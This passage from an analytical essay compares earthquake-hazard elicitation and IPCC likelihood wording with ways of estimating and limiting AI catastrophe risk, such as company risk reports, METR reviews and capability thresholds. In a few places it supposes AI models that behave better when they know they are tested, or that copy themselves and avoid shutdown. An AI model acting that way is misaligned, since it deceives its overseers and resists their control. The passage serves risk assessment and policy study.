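|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every 100 years | 6.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 28% |
| A | Every 100 years | 7.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 12% | 40% |
| A | Every 50 years | 6.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 28% | 68% |
| A | Every 50 years | 7.5 | 1 in 25,000 | 12% | 80% |
| B | Every 100 years | 6.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 87% |
| B | Every 50 years | 6.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 7% | 94% |
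| B | Every 100 years | 7.5 | 1 in 2,500 | 3% | 97% |
| B | Every 50 years | 7.5 | 1 in 1,250 | 3% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at one in 50,000, which is the median, and 95% at one in 2,500, which is the 95th percentile. The mean is the sum of each chance multiplied by its weight:

$$\bar h=\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_i h_i\approx 0.000073$$

or about one in 13,800. Model B has a fifth of the weight but contributes 79% of the mean. If the evaluators cut its weight from 20% to 10%, the median stays the same, the mean falls to about one in 21,700 and the 95th percentile falls to one in 5,000. With a limit of one in 20,000 on the mean, this change alone would decide whether the site passed.

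For new plants, the NRC uses the mean. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.208, from 2007, engineers find the shaking with a mean yearly chance of one in 10,000. They then increase that figure if the shaking with a chance of one in 100,000 is much stronger. The 1997 guide it replaced used the median, on which the Livermore and EPRI studies agreed more closely than on the mean.

A good argument for using the mean is that, if the weights are genuine probabilities, it is the overall probability that shaking exceeds the chosen strength in a year. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the hazard is about 15 times higher should take that possibility seriously, and the median does not reflect it. The mean's sensitivity to high estimates is therefore a fault only when those estimates have too much weight. Budnitz and colleagues nevertheless advise analysts to show decision makers the whole distribution,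 because a few unlikely high values can dominate the mean.

The evaluators also have to agree on what a branch represents. In an earlier study of severe accidents for the NRC, experts gave weights to five pressures at which the containment building of the Peach Bottom reactor, in Pennsylvania, might burst. Some of them wondered whether the building had a single, unknown bursting pressure or one that would vary by chance. The reviewers had understood the question in somewhat different ways. The study's team treated the pressure as fixed because the random variation seemed small. Without that decision, the experts' weights would have mixed answers to two questions.

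### Whose views the distribution represents

In 1997, the committee wanted the distribution to represent the views of the "informed technical community", meaning experts who had seen all the project's data and taken part in its discussions. Most experts would never do that, so the evaluators had to imagine what their colleagues would think if they had.

Many people ignored this special meaning, took "informed" to mean simply "expert", and concluded that a SSHAC study was a kind of opinion poll. In 2012, the NRC therefore changed the goal to representing the "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence. Evaluators still have to consider all the models that the wider community has proposed, but popularity isn't a reason to include a model in the tree. They have to explain why they left a model out, and they shouldn't include one they consider completely unsupported just to make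 the range look wide.

This instruction is clearer, and organisers don't have to count how many scientists hold each view. It also makes the result depend more on what a small group finds defensible. That may work well when the group shares a discipline and its standards of evidence. But the two sides of the 2023 AI project disagreed about what counts as good evidence, so a panel drawn from one side could exclude much of the other's reasoning even if it fully documented its decision.

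### Time, money and repeat studies

Budnitz and colleagues expected sponsors of the most important studies to spend a million dollars or more, in 1990s prices. Such studies also take a long time:

| Study | Level | Duration | Experts making the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI ground-motion models, 2004 | 3 | 1 year | One integrator, advised by a panel |
| Earthquake sources in the central and eastern US, 2011 | 3 | Just over 3 years | A team of about 15 |
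| Yucca Mountain earthquakes, 1998 | 4 | 4 years | 25 |
| Yucca Mountain volcanoes, second study, 2008 | 4 | More than 3 years | 8 |

Three years is acceptable for studying an earthquake hazard that hardly changes, but an AI study that took as long would describe models that companies had already replaced. Smaller panels can work faster. For the Yucca Mountain project, the Department of Energy also ran five studies on topics such as groundwater and corrosion, each of which had four or five experts and took about a year. A year is still slow compared with AI development, but a panel could keep its logic tree and revise only the branches that new evidence affects.

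Sponsors who spend this time and money hope for a result that lasts. The NRC expects any suitable group of experts to produce much the same distribution, because each group has to consider the whole community's models. The closest thing to a test comes from Yucca Mountain, where ten experts estimated in 1996 how likely a volcano was to disrupt the waste store. A second panel redid the work from the beginning, with new boreholes, better magnetic surveys and improved methods, and finished in 2008. The two distributions had a similar centre, body and range. This is encouraging, but six of the eight experts on the second panel had also been on the first, so the comparison tests whether new data changed people's minds more than whether different people would agree.

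PEGASOS, a Swiss Level 4 project completed in 2004, was more contentious. It covered four nuclear plant sites and produced higher mean hazards than studies from about 15 years earlier. The organisation managing the project traced most of the increase to faults in the older studies, which had mishandled the random variation in ground motion and contained a calculation error. The sponsors concluded that the SSHAC process itself led to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". The NRC considers that a later paper refuted this, although Kevin Coppersmith, one of the main advisers on the NRC's guidelines, had also been on the committee that designed the process.

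The sponsors' general worry is reasonable, because a procedure that tells every evaluator to cover the full range could encourage them to add branches without good cause. But errors in the older studies better explain most of this increase. The Swiss plants' owners later paid for a follow-up project that used the same process with better data. In the original study, one panel had to judge how the ground beneath the plants would respond to shaking, including properties of the soil and rock that engineers could have measured. The NRC concluded that expert judgment shouldn't replace data that a project can reasonably collect. For AI, this is an argument for testing what models can do before asking experts to guess.

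By 2009, the US Geological Survey had held three workshops to review experience with these studies. Many of the 40 or so scientists and engineers who took part had worked on them. Hanks and colleagues, who reported the results, expected the broad philosophy to last but the practical methods to keep changing. They recommended some flexibility because every study has its own difficulties.

Joint sponsorship may have been the most useful lesson from the original dispute. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI paid together for the new model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, so the regulator and the industry no longer had rival models. AI companies and regulators could also jointly fund a study, provided the companies didn't choose the evaluators.

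### Weights that nobody tests

The most serious objection to the SSHAC process is that nobody checks whether the evaluators' weights are accurate. Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines contain "no metric" for judging whether a study has captured the centre, body and range, and the NRC agrees that there is no realistic way to prove that it has. Confidence in the result has to come from the procedure, the documentation and the review panel. The review panel can confirm that evaluators considered a model and gave reasons for its weight, but a panel can follow every step and still be badly overconfident.

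In its guidelines, the NRC defends the process by contrasting it with classical elicitation, which it describes as extracting answers that experts already have. SSHAC evaluators learn during the project, build new models and have to justify them to their colleagues. Despite this difference, organisers could still test the evaluators by asking them calibration questions after the workshops, when they have finished learning.

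The NRC has supported such tests in another part of its work. In the 1990s, it and the European Commission jointly sponsored studies of the consequences of a reactor accident, including how radioactive material would spread through the air and affect people's health. The organisers asked about quantities that someone could in principle measure, and included calibration questions. For the atmospheric dispersion study mentioned earlier, researchers had released harmless tracers and measured them downwind, so the true answers were available.

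Performance weighting tests the experts but can leave most of them with no influence, while the SSHAC process keeps the whole range of defensible models but relies on untested weights. An organiser could combine the two by testing evaluators on recordings of recent earthquakes they hadn't seen and publishing the scores alongside their logic trees. As with the volcano forecasts, good scores on common events would be weaker evidence of how well the evaluators judge rare, very large ones.

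For AI catastrophe, the weights matter even more than in the example of the two ground-motion models. If a logic tree had just two branches, set at the 2023 project's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, its mean would exceed 1% once the higher branch had more than about 4.4% of the weight. Two evaluators who gave that branch 3% and 6% would both consider it unlikely, but only the second evaluator's mean would exceed a 1% threshold.

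The NRC has since extended its advice beyond earthquakes in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255), published in November 2024. It is for NRC staff who need expert judgment because data are sparse or a problem is too complex to model accurately. It adapts the SSHAC process into ten steps, from defining the problem to peer review. It also draws on three pilot projects in which experts estimated inputs for risk models. The guidance includes advice on training experts to estimate probabilities and on managing social pressure in workshops. Its goal is to represent the centre, body and range of "the technical community's views", which is closer to the 1997 wording than the 2012 wording. It describes several ways to combine experts' answers but leaves further guidance on weighting the experts to future work.

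## Reporting risk in graded wording

An earthquake study for a nuclear plant can take three years and covers a single hazard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has to grade a huge number of findings in each report, and for many of them nobody could defend a probability distribution. It therefore uses calibrated language, a fixed set of words for likelihood and confidence, each with an agreed meaning.

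A shared vocabulary helps hundreds of volunteer authors from different fields write one report. Without it, a physicist and an economist might both write "likely" and mean quite different probabilities. A shared vocabulary also lets authors avoid being more precise than they can justify. The IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100%, so an author can use the word when they are sure that something has at least a two in three chance of happening but can't choose between 70% and 95%.

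Authors can also report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. In 2013, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C eventually, the same range as in its reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. Much more research supported the range by 2013, but the numbers alone didn't show that. The distinction matters for risk limits too, because a 1% risk estimate based on decades of data is better supported than one based on a few people's guesses.

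### Evidence, confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules that IPCC authors have followed in both assessments since then. The authors of a chapter first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge whether agreement among scientists is low, medium or high. The two judgments form a grid, which determines what else the authors may report:

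| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | Confidence, if possible | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the evidence and agreement ratings | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible |

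Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises towards the top right of the grid, but there is no formula for it, and no level corresponds to a number. Authors are supposed to present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why.

Likelihood, by contrast, is a probability in words. The IPCC has seven standard terms and three extra ones (marked with an asterisk):

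| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap, so an event with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". "Likely" therefore sets a minimum probability, and "unlikely" a maximum. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy.

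Authors may state a likelihood only when they have a quantitative basis for it, such as observations, model runs or a formal expert elicitation. They should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding, and can then omit the confidence level. If their confidence is lower but they think a probability would still be useful, they must state both the likelihood and the confidence level. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. If they have a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer them to publish it instead of a likelihood term.

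Each author should write down a private judgment before the group discusses a finding, as in the IDEA protocol. The chapter must also contain a "traceable account" of how its authors got from the evidence to the grade. This lets outsiders challenge the reasoning, but nobody tests whether the authors' confidence is accurate, just as nobody tests the weights in an earthquake study.

### Changes since 2000

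The IPCC's first common guidance dates from 2000. Before that, as the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly recounts in *Uncertainty*, the IPCC's physical scientists used the kind of probability statements they used in their own work, and the group studying the impacts of climate change later added statements of confidence. The group studying ways to reduce emissions didn't use the common vocabulary until the 2007 report.

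Even in 2007, the three groups mostly used different scales. The physical scientists preferred likelihood, the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence, and the emissions group rated only evidence and agreement. Confidence was still defined numerically, with "high confidence" meaning about an eight in ten chance of being correct. Readers therefore had two scales that both looked like probabilities and no clear account of how they differed.

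In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and made six recommendations about uncertainty. The IPCC replied in *Annex A*, which compares its old and new guidance, and in a companion annex. The Council wanted every working group to rate evidence and agreement, explain its ratings, and state likelihoods in numbers as well as words. It also wanted authors to use formal elicitation where practical, give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and stop using the confidence scale to assign probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. A vague statement is hard to refute, so an author can be 80% confident in it without telling the reader much.

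The IPCC responded to the last point by removing the numbers from the confidence scale. This ended the confusion between two kinds of probability, but now only the likelihood statements can be tested against outcomes. When "high confidence" meant eight in ten, someone could in principle have tested the confidence ratings too, by collecting old findings and counting how many had turned out to be right, much as Cooke tests experts.

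Governments also bargain over the vocabulary, because their delegates approve each summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. During the 2021 approval meeting, Saudi Arabia repeatedly challenged wording that wasn't on the official scales and objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. The scientists kept the word but applied it to the warming of "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The scientists answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

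The scientists resisted pressure fairly well in these exchanges. A less visible problem, according to interviews that O'Reilly cites, is that some authors leave contentious findings out of the summary because they expect such arguments. She also objects that findings from fields such as anthropology often don't fit the scales, so they are less likely to become "key findings".

### How people read the words

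Readers don't reliably interpret the words as the IPCC intends. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions. A reader who makes this mistake underestimates a "very likely" danger and overestimates a "very unlikely" one. Printing the percentages next to the words brought the answers closer to the definitions.

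Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, review experiments in which readers disagreed more about positive terms such as "likely" than about negative ones such as "unlikely". Readers also interpreted the terms in line with what they already believed about the subject. This is a particular worry for AI because readers' beliefs about it differ so much. Two people with different views could read that a catastrophe is "unlikely" and each think that the experts agreed with them.

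IPCC authors have trouble with the words as well. In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. They asked what range of probabilities best represented four combinations of likelihood and confidence, both on their own and in sentences from IPCC reports. An answer counted as accurate if it fell entirely inside the official range:

| Wording | Official range | Accurate answers |
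|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Some of these results look worse than they are. When confidence was only medium, the scientists gave wider ranges that extended further towards 50%, and a wider range is less likely to fit inside a fixed one. Someone who reads "very unlikely, medium confidence" and answers 0–15% may be allowing for weak evidence, which is sensible even though it counts as a mistake. But weak evidence doesn't explain the results for high confidence, where half or more of the answers also fell outside the official range.

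The survey also suggests that many authors don't follow the grid. When evidence and agreement are both at their lowest, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence level, but only 12% of the scientists chose not to assign one. Of the 16 physical scientists, 13 or 14 said they used the guidance always or very often, but only about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers did. Many of the 346 people who opened the survey skipped questions, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the true figures could be lower.

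Another complaint is that the vocabulary makes IPCC reports sound too cautious. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 graded terms in the 2013 report on the physical science of climate change. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "low" to "medium", and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most extreme terms did not exceed 8% in any part of the report.

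Herrando-Pérez and colleagues contrast this with the overwhelming scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. But the guidance lets authors state well-established findings as plain facts, without a graded term, so a count of graded terms leaves out much of what scientists are surest about. An assessment should also spend many of its words on open questions. So the clustering doesn't prove that the authors were too cautious, but it does mean that most of the graded terms a policymaker reads are the vaguer ones.

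### Ice sheets and low confidence

Calibrated language is hardest to use for events that are poorly understood and would have very large consequences, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet. In the 2007 report, IPCC authors excluded a possible acceleration in ice flow from their sea-level projections because they didn't think they could assess it. They noted the omission, but a planner who relied on the headline range would have missed the possibility that mattered most for a sea wall. Under Mastrandrea's later guidance, authors were to describe the extremes, in words if they couldn't give numbers.

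For a future with very high emissions, the 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, with medium confidence. It also said that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out, with low confidence because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The summary's sea-level graph showed a higher path as a dashed line outside the shaded likely range. The higher projections drew partly on the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation.

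This was much better than leaving the possibility out, since planners of long-lived structures could now see it. But readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". Low confidence means that scientists don't trust the estimate much, so the danger could be larger or smaller than estimated. The summary also gave planners no probability for the 2 m rise. The 2019 panel had put probabilities on such extreme rises, but planners who want to use them have to decide how far to trust 22 experts, and the IPCC didn't want to make that judgment for them.

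### Letting confidence widen the range

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed in 2018 that scientists should assign confidence to a range of probabilities rather than directly to an event. With the same evidence, scientists can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one. They might have medium confidence that the chance of some event is below 10%, and high confidence that it is below 33%. These statements don't conflict, because the second gives up some precision to be safer from error.

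The idea also resolves a puzzle in the 2013 report, which stated with high confidence that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was likely (at least 66%) to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. This leaves at most 33% for everything outside that range, so the report should also have high confidence that the chance of more than 6 °C is at most 33%. But it stated with only medium confidence that more than 6 °C was very unlikely (at most 10%). If each event could have only one confidence level, the report would contradict itself. Under the proposal, the report can give the chance of more than 6 °C as at most 33% with high confidence and at most 10% with medium confidence.

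The three researchers represent each confidence level by a set of probability distributions. The set for high confidence contains every distribution in the set for medium confidence, plus others. A group of findings is consistent if a single nested collection of sets fits them all.

A decision maker can then choose a confidence level to suit the stakes. Suppose a company can spend $15 million to protect a warehouse, which would save $100 million if doubling carbon dioxide caused more than 6 °C of warming. The expected saving exceeds the cost if the probability of that much warming is above 15%. A city faces the same choice on a larger scale if protection costs $15 billion and could save $100 billion.

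The company could survive a mistake, so it might settle for medium confidence. Its range is 0–10%, which makes the expected saving at most $10 million, so it shouldn't buy the protection. The city has more to lose and might insist on high confidence. Its range is 0–33%, so the expected saving could be as much as $33 billion. If the city plans for the worst probability in its range, it should build. The two reach different decisions from the same evidence and the same ratio of cost to benefit because the city has to consider a wider range of probabilities.

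A regulator could treat AI similarly. A panel's medium-confidence range might be enough to decide whether a company must file extra reports, but for a system that could kill millions, the panel's whole high-confidence range would have to fall below the risk threshold. This would give companies a reason to produce better evidence, because it would narrow the range.

A practical weakness of the proposal, however, is that the IPCC's confidence levels have no numerical definition, so two panels with the same evidence could give "high confidence" ranges of quite different widths. Somebody also has to decide which stakes call for which level, and that isn't a scientific question. Another doubt, raised by Kause and colleagues, hardly counts against the proposal. The scientists they surveyed gave wider ranges when confidence was medium and yet were less accurate, but "accurate" there meant fitting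 inside the official range. The scientists widened their answers when told that the evidence was weaker, which is arguably an informal version of what Helgeson and his colleagues recommend.

### Words for the risk from AI

AI has a report comparable to the IPCC's, but no equivalent of the IPCC's scales. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes likelihood and disagreement in ordinary prose. It reports that expert opinion varies greatly on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

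Saying that expert opinion "varies greatly" is honest and close to what the IPCC's rules would require. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors may report only those two facts, without a likelihood or even a confidence level. But this wording gives a regulator very little help in judging whether a risk exceeds a threshold. Estimates might range from 0.1% to 1% or from 0.1% to 50%, and a reader can't tell how many experts hold each view. The report's writers could keep the cautious wording and print the spread of answers from existing surveys beside it.

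The IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse to solve the problem, because its lowest category covers everything from 0 to 1%. The 2022 tournament's two medians for extinction by 2030 would both count as "exceptionally unlikely", although one was 200 times the other and a limit could easily lie between them. In the 2023 project, the two groups' final medians of 0.12% and 20% both fall within "unlikely", so an author could truthfully report agreement between groups whose medians differ more than 150-fold. A useful scale for AI catastrophe would need several more steps below 1%, each perhaps a tenth of the one above, and forecasters would have to show that they can tell the steps apart.

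### What "low" leaves open

AI companies also grade their own risks in words. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic had called the overall risk "very low" but higher than before. These ratings show the direction of change, but not whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

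Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on smaller claims that also use graded words. It says that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist in the company's models without the company knowing, and that if it does exist, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" means at most 10%, as it does for the IPCC, and "somewhat likely" means at least 50%. If every failure to prevent harm led to a catastrophe, the chance of one from this source would be between zero and 5%. Few people would call 5% low, so the rating depends on more exact numbers than these words give.

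The "very unlikely" claim rests on four arguments. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, lead to "unlikely", and the other two, which concern training, lead to "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose each argument alone would halve the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. Four independent arguments would cut the odds to 1:16, or about 6%. If all four depended on the same assumption, such as that the models don't behave better when they know they are being tested, the probability could stay close to 33%.

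In October, METR, which tests advanced AI, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

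In the IPCC's terms, METR accepted Anthropic's likelihood but had much less confidence in it. A single word can't express both judgments. A regulator who knew only that Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator, had both settled on "low" would think the finding was secure, even though METR was saying that the same methods might well have produced the same answer if the risk had been higher. The reason for the rating also matters, because safety that comes from a model's training may carry over to its successor, while a rating based on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe might not hold for the next one.

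The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. IPCC authors also face pressure from governments during approval, but unlike Anthropic, they aren't assessing the safety of their own products.

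In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. She is right that auditing means little without them. A company could start by stating the harm, the period, a range of probabilities and its confidence in that range. For example, it could claim with medium confidence that the chance of its models causing a million deaths by the end of 2027 is below one in 10,000. Outsiders couldn't confirm such a small number directly, but they could check whether it was below a risk threshold, compare it with the company's next estimate and ask what evidence would change it.

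Anthropic's ratings for another danger, AI that automates research and development, show that a risk rating can also differ from the result of a capability test. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers thought the company hadn't adequately supported its February 2026 claim that this risk was "very low". By November the rating was "low", and the evaluators agreed with it in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

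## Limiting what a model can do

A model can cross a company's warning threshold for some ability while outside reviewers still think the risk is low, so a regulator has to decide whether its limits should apply to abilities or to risk. Abilities are easier to check, because testers can give a model virology problems, or a simulated company network to break into, and record how far it gets. People who disagree about the chance of disaster can still agree on what the model did, and they can agree beforehand that any model that passes such a test needs stronger safeguards.

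The two sides of the 2023 project on AI risk would have disagreed about whether AI had crossed a risk threshold of 1%. But both were willing to forecast whether tests would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A worried participant might support a rule triggered by that finding because it could prevent a catastrophe. A sceptic who thought the finding very unlikely might support the same rule because it would probably never take effect.

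*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few AI incidents to learn from, and because the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

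### The risk estimate behind a capability limit

A model's abilities matter to a regulator only because of the harm they might lead to. Koessler and colleagues call ability an imperfect proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A company that releases a model accepts some risk, even if it has never worked out how much. Anyone who decides that a model may be as good at virology as a graduate student, but no better, has therefore made an implicit risk estimate, which nobody can challenge unless it is written down.

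Unstated estimates can also be inconsistent. Without noticing, a company might set a limit on hacking that allows 100 times as much expected harm as its limit on biology. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make limits too strict.

They propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an ability could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers use for everyday decisions. Similarly, US nuclear regulators use general safety goals to decide which requirements all plants must meet.

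Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company could keep its threshold despite contrary estimates if it had good reasons to distrust them. This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it also gives companies an excuse to ignore unwelcome ones.

Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could counter this by checking the estimates, or by having different people assess each step towards a harm so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. Setting the capability threshold early should also help, because a company has less reason to bend an estimate before it has a finished product waiting for approval. Experts will still disagree about the risk, but they can argue about it before a release depends on the answer.

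### Asking what a test result would mean

A conditional question links a test to a risk. The organisers ask how likely an epidemic is, and how likely it would be if a model passed a certain test. If the second probability is above the risk threshold, passing that test can serve as the capability threshold.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put such questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. One of the conditions was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts'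 medians, from which the minimum number of extra expected deaths follows:

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in a year | Extra expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,200 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 950 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 100 |

For the virology test, the calculation is

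$$(0.015-0.003)\times 100{,}000=1{,}200$$

This figure is an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die. It is a minimum because an epidemic that qualified could kill millions.

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove nearly all the added risk when AI helped non-experts make influenza. The 0.4% figure doesn't apply to the virology test, though the safeguards would probably reduce the risk there too.

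With a risk threshold of 1% a year, these forecasts would have made the virology test a natural place for a capability threshold. But models had passed the test before the study appeared in July 2025. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April, which most participants had expected to happen after 2030.

The experts were badly wrong about the timing, but their conditional forecasts didn't depend on it. Anyone who had forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models passed the test should have moved to about 1.5% on hearing that models had passed, unless they had changed their mind about the test. That could be reasonable, because an early pass might mean the test was easier, or less relevant to real laboratory work, than they had thought. A regulator could ask experts to commit to their conditional forecasts beforehand and explain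 any later change.

A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of one ability. A model that matches top virologists on a test is probably better at many other things too, and the experts may have factored that into their forecasts. If a company made its model fail the test by removing some virology papers from its training data, the risk wouldn't necessarily return to 0.3%.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In a later survey connected with a laboratory trial, the median forecast for a similar event was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That survey had different respondents and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so it is only a rough guide to the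 spread in the earlier study.

Suppose one expert puts the initial risk at 0.005% and another at 1%, and both think that passing the virology test would multiply it by five. The first expects at least 20 extra deaths a year and the second at least 4,000. They could agree on a rule against any model that raises the risk fivefold and still disagree 200-fold about the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn against relative limits for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

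In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models a narrower risk, that individuals or very small groups will deliberately cause an epidemic. He estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. He then assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people draw up attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

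Under those conditions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and Righetti expects about 12,000 more deaths a year. This is ten times the earlier minimum because he estimates how many people an epidemic would kill, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His 90% range for the increased yearly chance is 0.15% to 13%. The median estimate from eleven reviewers rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti and his reviewers broadly agree, but a threshold of 0.8% would fall between their central estimates and well inside the range of uncertainty.

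### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, wants to replace single conditional questions with detailed models. Its researchers object that a company using only capability thresholds can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. The method that Murray and colleagues describe has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
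2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI models that are relevant to the attack.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve test problems of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that produces a range of possible yearly damage.

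With the finished model, an analyst can enter a new AI system's test score and get an updated risk estimate without consulting the experts again. The result could be a claim such as "we are 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year", which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold.

SaferAI built nine such models for cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The tests were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts used the IDEA protocol on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Even that scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons.

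For the eight scenarios without a human panel, the researchers asked an AI model to answer as five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which did have a panel, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human ones. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far too low.

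The human panel disagreed most about quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that this disagreement grew as the test problems became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This makes it harder for tests to settle the argument. A hacking test provides evidence about whether an attack would succeed, but very little about how many criminals would try one. Two experts could accept the same test result and chance of success, yet differ tenfold about the harm because they differ tenfold about the number of attackers.

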